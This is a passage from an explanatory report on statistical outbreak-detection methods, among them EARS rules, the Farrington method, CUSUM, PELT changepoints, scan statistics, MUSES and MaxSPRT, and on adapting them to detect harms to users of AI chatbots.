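| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 57% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 68% | 57% |
| C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 9% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% |
| Flexible Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% |

C1 would raise a false alarm about every 14 weeks. The flexible Farrington method would raise one about every two years, but it missed more than half of the outbreaks. It took 1.23 weeks on average to detect an outbreak. Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that none of the 21 methods was good enough to monitor a large surveillance system reliably.

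The EARS figures need some caution. The test settings appear to put the limits for C1 and C2 at about 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3, which would increase both detections and false alarms. The C3 result is also impossible under the usual settings, because whenever C2 is above 3, it alone adds more than 2 to C3, so C3 must detect everything that C2 does. The software must have calculated C3 differently or used a different limit.

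Simulated data may be tidier than real data, so Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) used 20 years of weekly reports from England and Wales for *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. They separated each disease's counts into an ordinary level and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added them back, so they knew where the outbreaks were.

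Across 959 diseases, the flexible method with a negative binomial limit cut the false alarm rate from 1.63% to 0.76%, but it also reduced the share of outbreaks detected from 57% to 51%. The average delay in detecting outbreaks of 11 weeks or more rose from 1.3 to over 2.4 weeks. Public Health England, which then ran the country's disease surveillance, adopted the new version anyway because the old one had raised too many false alarms.

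*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) simulated 16 kinds of daily series based on English health records. It compared EARS and the flexible Farrington method with RAMMIE, a regression that Public Health England had designed for daily counts. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the other rules whose specificity was above 90%, but it raised more false alarms than the Farrington method. RAMMIE raised about 17 a year (an average specificity of 95.3%), compared with about seven for the Farrington method (98.1%) and about 60 for the EARS rule C2 (83.4%).

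Outbreaks are fairly common in all of these tests. In Bédubourg and Le Strat's main test, every series had an outbreak within the 49 weeks they monitored. If a jump in harm from AI occurred only once every five years, about one in seven alarms from the flexible Farrington method would be real, and about one in 28 from C1. These estimates use the rates in the table and count each detected jump as one alarm.

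### How large a jump must be

The size of the count largely determines which jumps stand out. With a limit of three standard deviations, a jump must equal 3√(φμ) to reach the limit, or 3√(φ/μ) as a share of the expected count μ. A jump of exactly that size raises an alarm only about half the time, because chance may push the count down as well as up. The table assumes φ = 2.

| Expected weekly count | Jump that reaches the limit | Jump with an 80% chance of an alarm |
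| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 134% | 199% |
| 100 | 42% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 5.5% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because news and other shared influences affect large counts as much as small ones. If these influences typically change the underlying rate by 3% from week to week, a count of 10,000 has to jump by about 10% to reach the limit, and a jump of less than 9% won't reach it however large the count is.

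When analysts split a count into n equal parts, the percentage jump needed to trigger an alarm in each part is √n times as large. A national count of 1,000 a week has to jump by 13%. If analysts split it by day, each day's count of 143 has to jump by 35%. If they split it into 50 equal regions instead, each region's weekly count of 20 has to jump by 95%. Splitting by both day and region raises the figure to roughly 250%.

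Every additional series brings its own false alarms, but splitting is still worthwhile when the jump is concentrated. If contacts double in one of the 50 regions, the national count rises by only 2%, too little to notice, but the region's own count just passes its limit. Daily counts can also give a warning several days before the weekly total is ready.

### Which AI events would stand out

A faulty update can be easy to detect because it may reach every user within days. In the previous section's example, a company expected about 25,700 conversations a day in which users showed serious distress, with a standard deviation of about 800, so the limit is about 9% above the expected count. If a faulty update increased these conversations by half among the users who had it, releasing it to everyone would raise the daily count by 50%. Releasing it to 10% of users would raise the count by only 5%,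 which would probably not trigger an alarm. Companies that release updates gradually should therefore count these conversations separately for users who have the new version.

A feature for teenagers needs counts split by age. If under-18s account for 5% of these conversations and the feature doubles how many they have, the total again rises by only 5%. The doubling would be obvious in a separate series for under-18s, which would start from about 1,300 a day. Outsiders could not run this check on OpenAI's June release because it excludes under-18s.

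A viral false claim might spread and fade within a week, so catching it requires daily counts and a rule that reacts quickly, such as C2. But the draft definition of misinformation would not count a new claim until fact-checkers had rated it false. The number of posts or chatbot questions about the vaccine might jump sooner, but that would show only that people were talking about the vaccine.

### Choosing a rule

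National agencies generally use different rules for weekly and daily data. UKHSA runs the flexible Farrington method every week (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*). Germany's Robert Koch Institute was also using it in 2019 (*Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection*, 2019).

For daily data, the CDC's national platform offers a rule that switches between two methods. According to CDC's *Anomaly Detection*, the platform first fits a regression with a trend and day-of-the-week effects. If the regression explains at least 60% of the variation in the baseline, adjusted for the number of terms, the platform uses it to set the limit. Otherwise, it uses an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which is better suited to small counts. According to CDC's *alert switch*, the baseline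 is only 28 days long by default.

Noufaily and colleagues found that the ranking of the rules hardly depended on the type of series, and advised agencies to choose one rule based on their priorities and use it for every series. But they simulated seven years of data for each series, so they don't settle what to do when the history is short, as it usually is with AI. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

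| Available data | Rule | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One to four weeks of daily counts | C2 with a minimum standard deviation | Expect frequent false alarms |
| One to two months, averaging fewer than 10 a day | EWMA | Only very large jumps will stand out |
| One to two months, with larger counts and a weekly pattern | Regression with day-of-the-week effects | It cannot allow for the season |
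| At least three years of weekly counts | Flexible Farrington | It may miss moderate jumps |
| A stable count with no season or growth | Control chart | Check regularly that the count is still stable |

An AI company's usage records will often fall in the middle rows, because products and classifiers change so frequently that older counts may not be comparable with recent ones. A helpline with long-standing records could use the Farrington method for its total contacts.

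England had a similar lack of history during the COVID-19 pandemic, so Simms and colleagues shortened the Farrington baseline to 42 days. Their system produced daily results for 316 local areas. An area received a red rating if its count passed the limit on at least two of the last 14 days, or was above the expected count on at least 12 of them. The second condition can detect a moderate rise that never passes the limit. It would be met by chance only 0.6% of the time if the days were independent and each were equally likely to be above or below the expected count. Simms and colleagues could not measure the system's sensitivity or specificity, because nobody knew exactly when and where infections had risen.

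Simms and colleagues also found that adjusting for exposure can cause false alarms. Their regression initially used the number of tests as its offset. When secondary schools began regular testing in March 2021, the number of tests rose sharply and the share that were positive fell. About a week later, testing declined and the positive share rose again. More areas turned red, even though the change was mostly due to who was being tested, so they removed the offset.

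The same could happen with a chatbot. If a popular image tool doubled the number of conversations for a month, the expected number of distressed conversations would also double, which could hide a real increase. After the craze ended, the baseline would still contain many conversations about images, so the expected rate of distress would be too low and cause false alarms. Analysts can guard against this by running the rule both with and without the offset, and by excluding conversations unrelated to the harm from the exposure count.

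## Finding slow trends, affected groups and unforeseen harms

The alarm rules described so far are designed to detect sudden jumps in a count. Other methods are needed to find harms that grow by a fraction of a percent each week, affect only a small group, or take a form that nobody has yet defined.

### How a moving baseline hides a slow rise

Suppose that 10,000 conversations a week meet the definition of some harm, with a standard deviation of 100, and that the number starts to grow by 0.25% a week. After a year, it is about 14% higher. Analysts using C2 compare each week's count with the counts from seven earlier weeks, after a gap of two weeks. The middle of those seven weeks is six weeks ago, so the comparison covers only six weeks of growth, however long the growth has lasted. The count exceeds the seven-week average by about 150 conversations early on and 170 after a year, or roughly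 1.3 to 1.6 standard deviations. The lower figure allows for growth within the seven weeks, which inflates the standard deviation that C2 calculates from them. C2's limit is 3 standard deviations, so on average the count never reaches it.

The count would still exceed the limit by chance in about one week in ten, compared with one in 65 if nothing were changing. But these alarms would be scattered and no more frequent after a year than after three months, so staff might well dismiss them as false.

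With a gap of ten weeks instead of two, the average excess would just reach the limit, although the rule would then be comparing different seasons. Another common precaution is to correct suspected outbreaks before they enter the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a system that does this automatically, but it identifies outbreaks by its detection limit, so it does not correct a slow rise that stays below that limit.

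A regression that includes a trend can completely hide a slow rise. Noufaily and colleagues point out that the flexible Farrington method nearly always includes a trend, whether or not it is statistically significant.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total of how far each count is above a fixed baseline. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The usual formula is

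S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (y_t − μ₀)/σ − k)

where y_t is this week's count, μ₀ is the baseline, σ is the standard deviation, and k is an allowance that analysts subtract every week. The total starts at zero, cannot go below zero, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit, h. In ordinary weeks, the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. If the average count rises by more than kσ, the total tends to climb.

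The table shows both methods applied to the example, without chance variation. The CUSUM uses a fixed baseline of 10,000, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both excesses are in units of the original standard deviation, which is 100.

| Week | Count | Excess over seven earlier weeks | Excess over fixed baseline | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,025 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,050 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
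| 3 | 10,075 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10,100 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 10,126 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 10,151 | 1.29 | 1.51 | 2.52 |
| 7 | 10,176 | 1.40 | 1.76 | 3.79 |
| 8 | 10,202 | 1.48 | 2.02 | **5.30** |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 8, when the count is only 2% above its old level. If the counts were independent and followed a bell curve, the same settings would produce a false alarm about once every 930 weeks, or 18 years.

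The best allowance, k, depends on the size of the change analysts want to detect. The standard rule is to set k to half that change, measured in standard deviations (Bourazas 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). The common default of 0.5 therefore suits a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with a limit of 5 detects such a rise after about 10 weeks on average, while a control chart with a limit of three standard deviations takes about 44. A smaller k would detect smaller changes but require a higher CUSUM limit, h, to prevent false alarms, which would slow the response to large changes.

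The advantage also appears in real data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data (2025)* applies both kinds of chart to records of escalator faults and repairs. The CUSUM passed even a strict limit by the 16th observation, while the control chart never raised an alarm, because no single observation was extreme enough.

Fricker and colleagues compared a CUSUM with the EARS rules on simulated daily counts, with every method set to raise one false alarm per 100 days on average. In one set of tests, they added outbreaks that peaked at a quarter of the average count. The EARS rules C1 and C2 detected about 25% to 35% of the outbreaks that lasted 15 days, and the best CUSUM detected nearly 80%. C1 and C2 were sometimes a day or two faster on the outbreaks they detected.

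However, that CUSUM had no fixed baseline. It added up the errors of a regression with a trend term, which Fricker and colleagues refitted each day to the latest 56 days of data. This works for an outbreak of 15 days, but a rise lasting many months would soon become part of the fitted trend, so for slow harms a fixed baseline is as important as the running total.

The warning sign for some AI harms is a fall in numbers, as when young people stop calling a helpline. The formula above detects only rises, so analysts would need a second CUSUM that adds up shortfalls.

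### Harmless growth

A CUSUM of raw counts raises the same alarm if more people use the product but the harm stays equally common. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 0.6% a week between October 2025 and February 2026. If the 10,000 conversations had grown at that rate, the CUSUM would have raised an alarm in week 5, even if no user's risk had risen.

Including exposure in the baseline solves this problem, but the CUSUM then adds up any small, lasting error in the expected count. In this example, one standard deviation is 1% of the count, so if a new classifier flagged 1% more conversations than the old one, the CUSUM would typically raise an alarm after about 10 weeks.

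A standard deviation of 100 is also optimistic, because it includes only chance variation. In the previous section's example, news and other shared influences added 3% weekly variation. Including that here would raise the standard deviation to about 316 and delay the alarm from week 8 to week 17. Shared influences can also last for several weeks, and a CUSUM adds up their effects as if they were harm.

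England has used CUSUMs to monitor hospital deaths, with high alert thresholds and an adjustment for the mix of patients. Even so, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that about one in five alerts could be due to chance alone.

### Finding when a change happened

Changepoint detection divides a series into segments and estimates the dates on which its level shifted. A widely used method is PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), introduced by Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. PELT chooses the set of breaks with the lowest total of

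misfit within each segment + β × number of breaks

where β is a penalty for each break. Without the penalty, the best fit would put every week in its own segment.

Here are invented counts for ten weeks, with a standard deviation of 10:

90, 108, 100, 95, 107, 112, 131, 120, 126, 111

The misfit of a segment is the sum of its values' squared distances from their average, divided by the variance of 100. A common penalty for each break is p × ln(n), where p is the number of quantities the break adds to the model and n is the number of weeks. Here each break adds two quantities, its date and the new average, so the penalty over 10 weeks is 2 × ln(10), or about 4.6.

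| Breaks | Misfit | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| After week 5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | **10.0** |
| After weeks 1 and 6 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 13.3 |

PELT therefore reports one break, after week 5, where the average rises from 100 to 120. A second break would improve the fit by less than its penalty.

To avoid checking every possible set of breaks, PELT works through the series and stores the best total for each week s:

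F(s) = the lowest value, over all earlier weeks t, of F(t) + misfit from week t + 1 to week s + β

Here t is the last week before the most recent break. PELT also permanently discards any t that can no longer be the best choice, which is the "pruning" in its name. If breaks keep occurring as the series gets longer, computing time grows roughly in proportion to its length instead of the square of its length. The speed hardly matters for one series of weekly counts but helps a company with thousands of series.

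Abraham and colleagues used PELT to date the shift in deepfake incidents. They warn that turning such breaks into phases of harm takes interpretation, and that analysts might draw the boundaries differently. A slow rise is especially easy to misread because PELT, with the misfit defined as above, would divide steady growth into a series of level segments. If a new model came out just as one of these segments began, analysts could blame it for a trend that started months earlier.

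Finding a break afterwards is also much easier than finding it as it happens, because the analyst can see what came next. If analysts had run PELT each week on the ten counts above, it would have found nothing in week 6, the first week at the higher level. In week 7 it would have found a break but dated it a week late, and it would have corrected the date only in week 10. A live method has to raise an alarm without the later counts, so it must trade speed against false alarms.

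Claims of early warning based on past data often overlook this difference. In *Application of change point analysis to daily influenza-like illness emergency department visits*, Kass-Hout, Xu and colleagues applied another changepoint method to flu-like illness in four US states from October 2008 to October 2010. They found 32 changepoints, including a rise of 0.26 percentage points on 25 July 2009. The EARS alarms for that year's second flu wave began on 16 August, so they suggest that the July changepoint might have given health officials more time to prepare. But they calculated the size of the July rise using data up to the next changepoint, on 14 August, so nobody could have known it in July. A fair test would have rerun the method every day using only the data available by then.

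Changepoints are therefore more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one. After a CUSUM alarm, for example, analysts could use PELT to estimate when the rise began and check what else changed around that date.

### Searching for the affected group

Even a perfectly measured total can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose English speakers account for 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful conversations a week and Portuguese speakers for 500. An update makes the chatbot slightly safer in English, cutting the English count by 5% to 9,025, but the Portuguese count doubles to 1,000. The total is now 10,025, only a quarter of a standard deviation higher. No rule based on the total would detect the change, and the company might reasonably report that the update had made no difference.

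Analysts can monitor Portuguese conversations separately if they suspect a problem there. When they don't know where to look, they can use a scan statistic, which searches many overlapping groups and time periods for the one whose count is most surprising. Martin Kulldorff developed the best-known version for maps in 1997. It draws circles of different sizes around many locations and compares the number of cases inside each circle with the number expected. The same method works for age groups, languages or versions of a chatbot.

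To compare groups of different sizes, the method gives each one a score based on a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a raised rate than the normal rate. If a group has C cases and the baseline is B, the score is

F = C × ln(C/B) + B − C

when C is greater than B, and zero otherwise. This assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The likelihood ratio itself is e^F.

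| Group | Expected cases, B | Observed cases, C | Increase | Score, F | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 2,000 | 2,100 | 5% | 2.5 | 12 |
| Medium | 20 | 35 | 75% | 4.6 | 98 |
| Small | 2 | 9 | 350% | 6.5 | 690 |

The small group has the highest score, although it has only seven extra cases and the large group has 100. In the Portuguese example, the score would be 193.

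The highest score will always look impressive because the method picks it from so many. To allow for this, analysts generate many artificial datasets in which no group has a raised rate, run the whole search on each, and record its highest score. They take the cluster found in the real data seriously only if its score is higher than nearly all of these.

Detecting a slow harm requires long time periods. If a group's count doubles from two cases a week to four, its score is 0.8 after one week but about 20 after half a year. The expected counts must come from before the rise began, or the method will have the same problem as C2.

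A scan can search only the groups recorded in the data. A company will usually know a user's language and which version of the chatbot replied, but not whether the user lives alone or has a history of psychosis. If the people at risk are spread across every language and version, the harm to them will stay hidden in every group the analysts can search.

### Learning new categories from the text

All the methods so far count something that analysts have already defined. Neill's *Pre-syndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* describes an event that no health department would have defined in advance. On 28 November 2014, nine people arrived at one New York hospital within 17 minutes, nearly all saying they had drunk "tainted coffee". A system with fixed syndromes might have added them to a much larger group, such as stomach complaints, where nine extra cases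 would be hard to notice.

Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, describe a system called MUSES that found this cluster. They call the approach "presyndromic" because it learns categories from the text instead of starting with a list of syndromes. It works as follows:

1. A topic model learns 25 ordinary topics from past emergency complaints. A topic is a set of words with probabilities, so one topic might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea".
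2. Every hour, the model learns 25 new topics from the last three hours of complaints. It keeps the old topics fixed, so the new ones tend to capture words and combinations of words that the old ones explain badly.
3. The system assigns each complaint to its most likely topic.
4. A scan statistic searches the new topics for clusters by hospital, age range, sex and time of arrival, using the score above.
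5. Staff can mark a topic as one to monitor or one to ignore, and the system remembers it.

Without step 5, the system would keep reporting things such as car accidents. The scan in step 4 covers 25 topics, 53 hospitals (searched separately or all together), three choices for sex and three lengths of time, which makes more than 12,000 combinations before counting age ranges.

### The New York evaluation

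Nobles and colleagues compared MUSES with a method that searches for unusual increases in single keywords, testing both on about 28 million emergency visits in New York between 2010 and 2016. Staff at the city's health department rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had found each one. They judged whether each cluster was a meaningful group of cases and, if so, whether it was highly relevant to public health.

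| Result | MUSES | Keyword method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful clusters among the top 500 | 320 (64%) | 246 (49%) |
| Clusters reported to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |
| Highly relevant clusters among the top 200 | 26 | 17 |

In a second blinded test, on data from January to September 2016, the staff rated the top five clusters for each day from two versions of MUSES. One version learned from their feedback every two weeks and the other never changed. The version with feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the fixed version. It also showed the staff three clusters resembling ones they had asked it to ignore, compared with 78 for the fixed version.

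MUSES was clearly better than the keyword method, and feedback made it better still. But five clusters a day for 38 weeks is about 1,330 clusters, so even with feedback only about one in 27 was highly relevant. The first test also gave MUSES an advantage that a live system would not have, because MUSES learned its ordinary topics from a sample from all six years. Neither test measured how many real events MUSES missed, since nobody had a complete list of them.

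COVID-19 was a harder test of early warning. Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES on New York's records from March to June 2020 and listed the 33 highest-scoring clusters, at least 30 of which were related to COVID-19. The earliest of these dates from 17 or 18 March, more than two weeks after the city confirmed its first case on 1 March. Lower-scoring clusters may have appeared sooner, but the published list shows MUSES detecting a large outbreak that was already widely known. Nobles and colleagues recommend using MUSES alongside ordinary surveillance, as a safety net for unusual events.

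### Applying it to conversations and complaints

The developers have published the code for MUSES, according to the Machine Learning for Good Laboratory's *Pre-Syndromic Surveillance* page, so an AI company could try it on its own records. But the results would probably be worse than in New York, for several reasons.

Patients in an emergency department all have a health problem, whereas people talk to chatbots about every new film, exam question and piece of gossip. Most new topics would therefore be harmless, and staff would spend their time marking them to be ignored. It would be better to run the method only on conversations that a classifier has already flagged for distress or another broad sign of trouble, although it would then miss any harm that shows no such sign.

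Conversations are also much longer than the notes MUSES was built for, so a company would probably use short AI-written summaries, like those in Clio. Summaries would remove misspellings, such as the dozens of ways of writing "vomiting" that Neill describes in New York's records. But they could also hide new harms. If users began to describe a new kind of delusion about a chatbot, the model might summarise every case as "emotional support", and no new topic would appear. Changing the model could also introduce new wording that looked like a new harm. Nobles and colleagues warn of similar false alarms when a hospital upgrades its software or adopts new terms.

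Complaints to a company, a regulator or a consumer helpline are closer to emergency notes because they are short and each describes a problem, so a pre-syndromic system would probably work better on them. But people complain only about harms they have noticed and blamed on the product, and a news story can prompt hundreds of similar complaints within days.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. MUSES looks for clusters that form within three hours, which suits detecting tainted coffee but not a habit that spreads over a year. Nobles and colleagues also advise relearning the ordinary topics every few months. A slowly emerging harm would by then be part of the past data, so the system would learn it as an ordinary topic, the same problem that a moving baseline causes with numerical data. For slow harms, a company could compare each month's conversations with topics learned from a fixed earlier year,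 though many of the differences will be harmless.

Clio's minimum cluster size would probably remove a group as small as the nine coffee drinkers, so company staff, who can switch that protection off, would have to run the search.

A company could measure all of this before relying on the method. It could invent a harm, add increasing numbers of artificial conversations about it to old records, and see how many it takes before the system reports them to staff who don't know what to look for. Repeating the test with the same number of conversations spread over a day, a month and a year would show how much slower growth reduces the chance of detection.

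## Limiting false alarms

A system that searches thousands of series, groups and topics will often raise false alarms by chance. It can also raise them because a classifier has mislabelled the records being counted. People often confuse these two errors, but a remedy for one does little for the other. A stricter alarm limit reduces alarms due to chance, while correcting a miscounted series takes a better classifier or people to check its labels.

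### Wrongly flagged users

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% searches the conversations of a million users for signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that 0.07% of the users show such signs, which is the weekly share OpenAI published.

| | Users | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases | 700 | 630 |
| Everyone else | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

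Only 39% of the flagged users are real cases, even though the classifier wrongly flags just one non-case in 1,000.

False flags need not distort a trend if their number stays constant. But if an update lowers the specificity from 99.9% to 99.85%, false flags rise to 1,499 and total flags rise by 31%. Real cases would have to increase by 79% to raise the total by the same amount. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the spurious rise then looks even less like chance.

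The most reliable check on false alarms is to have people read the flagged records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues did this in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), using notes on 215,712 mental health patients at one US medical centre. They searched the notes for AI-related key words, kept patients with a psychotic disorder, and discarded incidental matches by hand. Of the 73 patients left, 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Only the other 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis.

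Bergson and colleagues report a rate of 0.013% among mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI reports 0.07% of users in one week. Bergson and colleagues argue that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's, but there is no reason to expect rates for such different populations and periods to match. Reading every flagged conversation is also slow, so for weekly surveillance, staff could read a random sample and use it to estimate how many of the rest are real.

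### Alarms due to chance

Even with perfect labels, counts vary. Monitoring 20 indicators in 50 regions every day takes 20 × 50 × 365 = 365,000 tests a year. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, 0.135% of ordinary counts exceed it, which makes about 490 false alarms a year. This assumes that the counts follow a bell curve and that the analysts have the standard deviation right. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than they think, the limit is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and false alarms rise to about 2,270 a year.

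Each day, England's syndromic surveillance service tested more than 12,000 data series and raised about 100 alarms, according to *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019). Epidemiologists judged that one alarm in 1,000 called for public health action and six in 1,000 for further monitoring. Many of the rest were probably real rises that didn't matter, but someone still had to assess them.

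### Stricter limits

The simplest remedy is to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms and raise the limit to match. The time has to apply to the whole system, because a limit of three standard deviations gives one false alarm every two years on a single daily series but more than one a day across 1,000 such series. The table shows the drawbacks of stricter limits.

| Aim for all 1,000 series | Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting a jump of 4 standard deviations on its first day |
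| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 3.00 | 490 | 84% |
| One false alarm a month | 3.99 | 12 | 50% |
| 5% chance of any false alarm all year | 5.14 | 0.05 | 13% |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable 5% by the number of tests. *Advances in spatiotemporal models for non-communicable disease surveillance* describes it as widely used but conservative.

An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, works as follows for 1,000 tests and a target of 10%:

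1. For each test, calculate the p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if nothing has changed.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 0.0001 (10% divided by 1,000), the next with 0.0002, the next with 0.0003, and so on.
4. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and raise an alarm for that test and every test before it.

If the five smallest p-values are 0.00002, 0.00015, 0.00028, 0.0009 and 0.0013, and no larger one is within its limit, the method raises three alarms. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would raise only the first.

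The limit loosens when many series rise together, so this method is well suited to detecting a faulty update that affects many regions. A harm confined to one region must raise its series past the strictest limit, about 3.7 standard deviations. If the tests are independent, the method also raises at least one false alarm on 10% of days when nothing has changed, or about 36 days in a quiet year.

Other versions handle tests that arrive one after another. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) draws on alpha-investing, in which each test uses part of an error budget and each discovery restores some of it. When real events are rare, the budget can run low, and the threshold for a discovery then becomes very strict.

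Analysts can also wait for confirmation before raising an alarm. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* illustrates a rule that requires several consecutive days above the threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, requiring two days would cut the 490 false alarms to fewer than one a year if successive days were independent, but they rarely are. The rule delays every alarm by at least a day and misses any spike that lasts only one day.

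### Repeated looks at the same question

After a chatbot update, analysts might add each week's cases to a running total and test the total again. Every new test is another chance for a false alarm, so applying the usual 5% limit each time would produce at least one far more than 5% of the time.

Vaccine researchers have a well-tried way to limit false alarms. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network covering about nine million people, compares vaccinations with later diagnoses every week. Its analysts initially tested whether the data fitted a particular increase in risk better than no increase, but the choice of increase could reverse the conclusion (Davis 2013, in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). For example, if analysts expect 100 cases and observe 120, the data fit a 20% increase better than no increase, but fit no increase much better than a doubling.

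Martin Kulldorff, who also developed the scan statistic, solved this with MaxSPRT (the maximized sequential probability ratio test), which uses whichever increase fits the data best. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, set out a version that works as follows:

1. Before starting, fix the number of looks, the expected count at each look, and the acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole period, such as 5%.
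2. Simulate many histories in which the risk has not changed. At each look, calculate the scan statistic's score, O × ln(O/E) + E − O, where O is now the total observed so far and E the total expected.
3. Record the highest score in each history, and find the critical value that only 5% of these exceed.
4. Raise an alarm the first time the real score exceeds the critical value.

Suppose the critical value is 3.5 and analysts expect 10 cases by a certain week. The score is 3.2 with 19 cases and 3.9 with 20, so the alarm comes at the 20th case. A single test planned for that week would have needed only 16 cases. The alarm requires four more because analysts can look every week.

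The network's best-known success was with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Weekly monitoring showed that young children who received it were about twice as likely to have seizures as children who received the same protection in two separate injections. After further analyses confirmed this, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose, unless parents preferred the combination.

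However, MaxSPRT limits only the false alarms caused by chance. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of the network's monitoring of five vaccines. The monitoring had produced ten alarms. One led to a change in national policy, and the other nine were spurious. Besides chance, the causes of the spurious alarms included inaccurate background rates, changes in diagnostic coding and unsuitable comparison groups.

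Schuemie and colleagues measured this kind of error with negative controls, outcomes that a vaccine almost certainly does not cause. They chose 93 for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, including bruised toes, and compared their rates after vaccination with rates from the previous year. A sound method should have raised alarms for about 5% of them.

| Adjustment | False alarms |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% |
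| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Negative controls only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

To adjust for the error, they estimated how far the results for the negative controls strayed from "no effect" beyond what chance would explain, and added errors of that size to the simulations in step 2. In their simulated tests, this adjustment often made the method miss more real effects. The problem was also much smaller when they compared each person's risk after vaccination with the same person's risk at other times. That design had a false alarm rate of only 4.3% without any adjustment.

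An AI company could pick 50 to 100 topics that an update should not affect, such as sprained ankles or lost luggage, and see how often its detection method raises an alarm about them. If the method raises an alarm for 20% of these topics, an alarm about self-harm deserves little trust.

Monitoring with methods like MaxSPRT works best for sudden outcomes soon after a brief exposure, and less well for outcomes that take months or years (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*). It would therefore suit watching for the effects of a model update better than watching for user dependence. Most sequential tests also assume that earlier data stay the same, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, so relabelling old conversations partway through monitoring would invalidate the critical value.

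### Agreement between sources

Requiring several sources to agree can remove most false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 367 COVID-19 outbreaks in 97 US counties. It compared a model that combined many sources with the best single Google search term and with a naive rule that raised an alarm whenever confirmed cases rose from one week to the next.

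| Method | Outbreaks with an early warning | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any rise in cases | 337 (92%) | 617 |
| Search for "How long does covid last?" | 237 (65%) | 374 |
| Combined sources | 254 (69%) | 110 |

Combining sources removed 507 of the naive rule's false alarms but lost 83 of its early warnings. Some of those 83 may have been luck, because the naive rule raised alarms often and any alarm up to six weeks before an outbreak counted as early.

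Disagreement between sources can also suggest a false alarm. In January 2023, US health agencies announced that the Vaccine Safety Datalink had detected a possible rise in strokes among people aged 65 and over after a COVID-19 booster. No other monitoring system had detected the rise, and it faded over eight weeks, according to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*. Xu, Sy and colleagues later examined 4,933 strokes and found no increased risk within 21 days of vaccination (*Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2024). They found a doubled risk over 42 days in people under 65 who had a flu vaccine on the same day, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after they checked the medical charts. They had compared many subgroups, so one such result is unsurprising.

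Agreement between sources is convincing only if they are independent. If two independent series each raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, both should do so in the same week about once in 10,000 weeks, or 190 years. But if a common cause sets off both in one week out of 100, both will raise a false alarm about every two years. For AI harms, the most likely common cause is news coverage.

### Publicity

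In New Zealand, patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine switched to a generic version. Before any news coverage, the national monitoring centre received an average of six reports of adverse reactions a month. It received about 26 a month after newspaper stories about the switch, and about 79 a month during four months of television coverage, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. Some patients may have been reporting symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. Others may have felt worse because they expected to, so publicity can increase actual harm as well as the number of reports.

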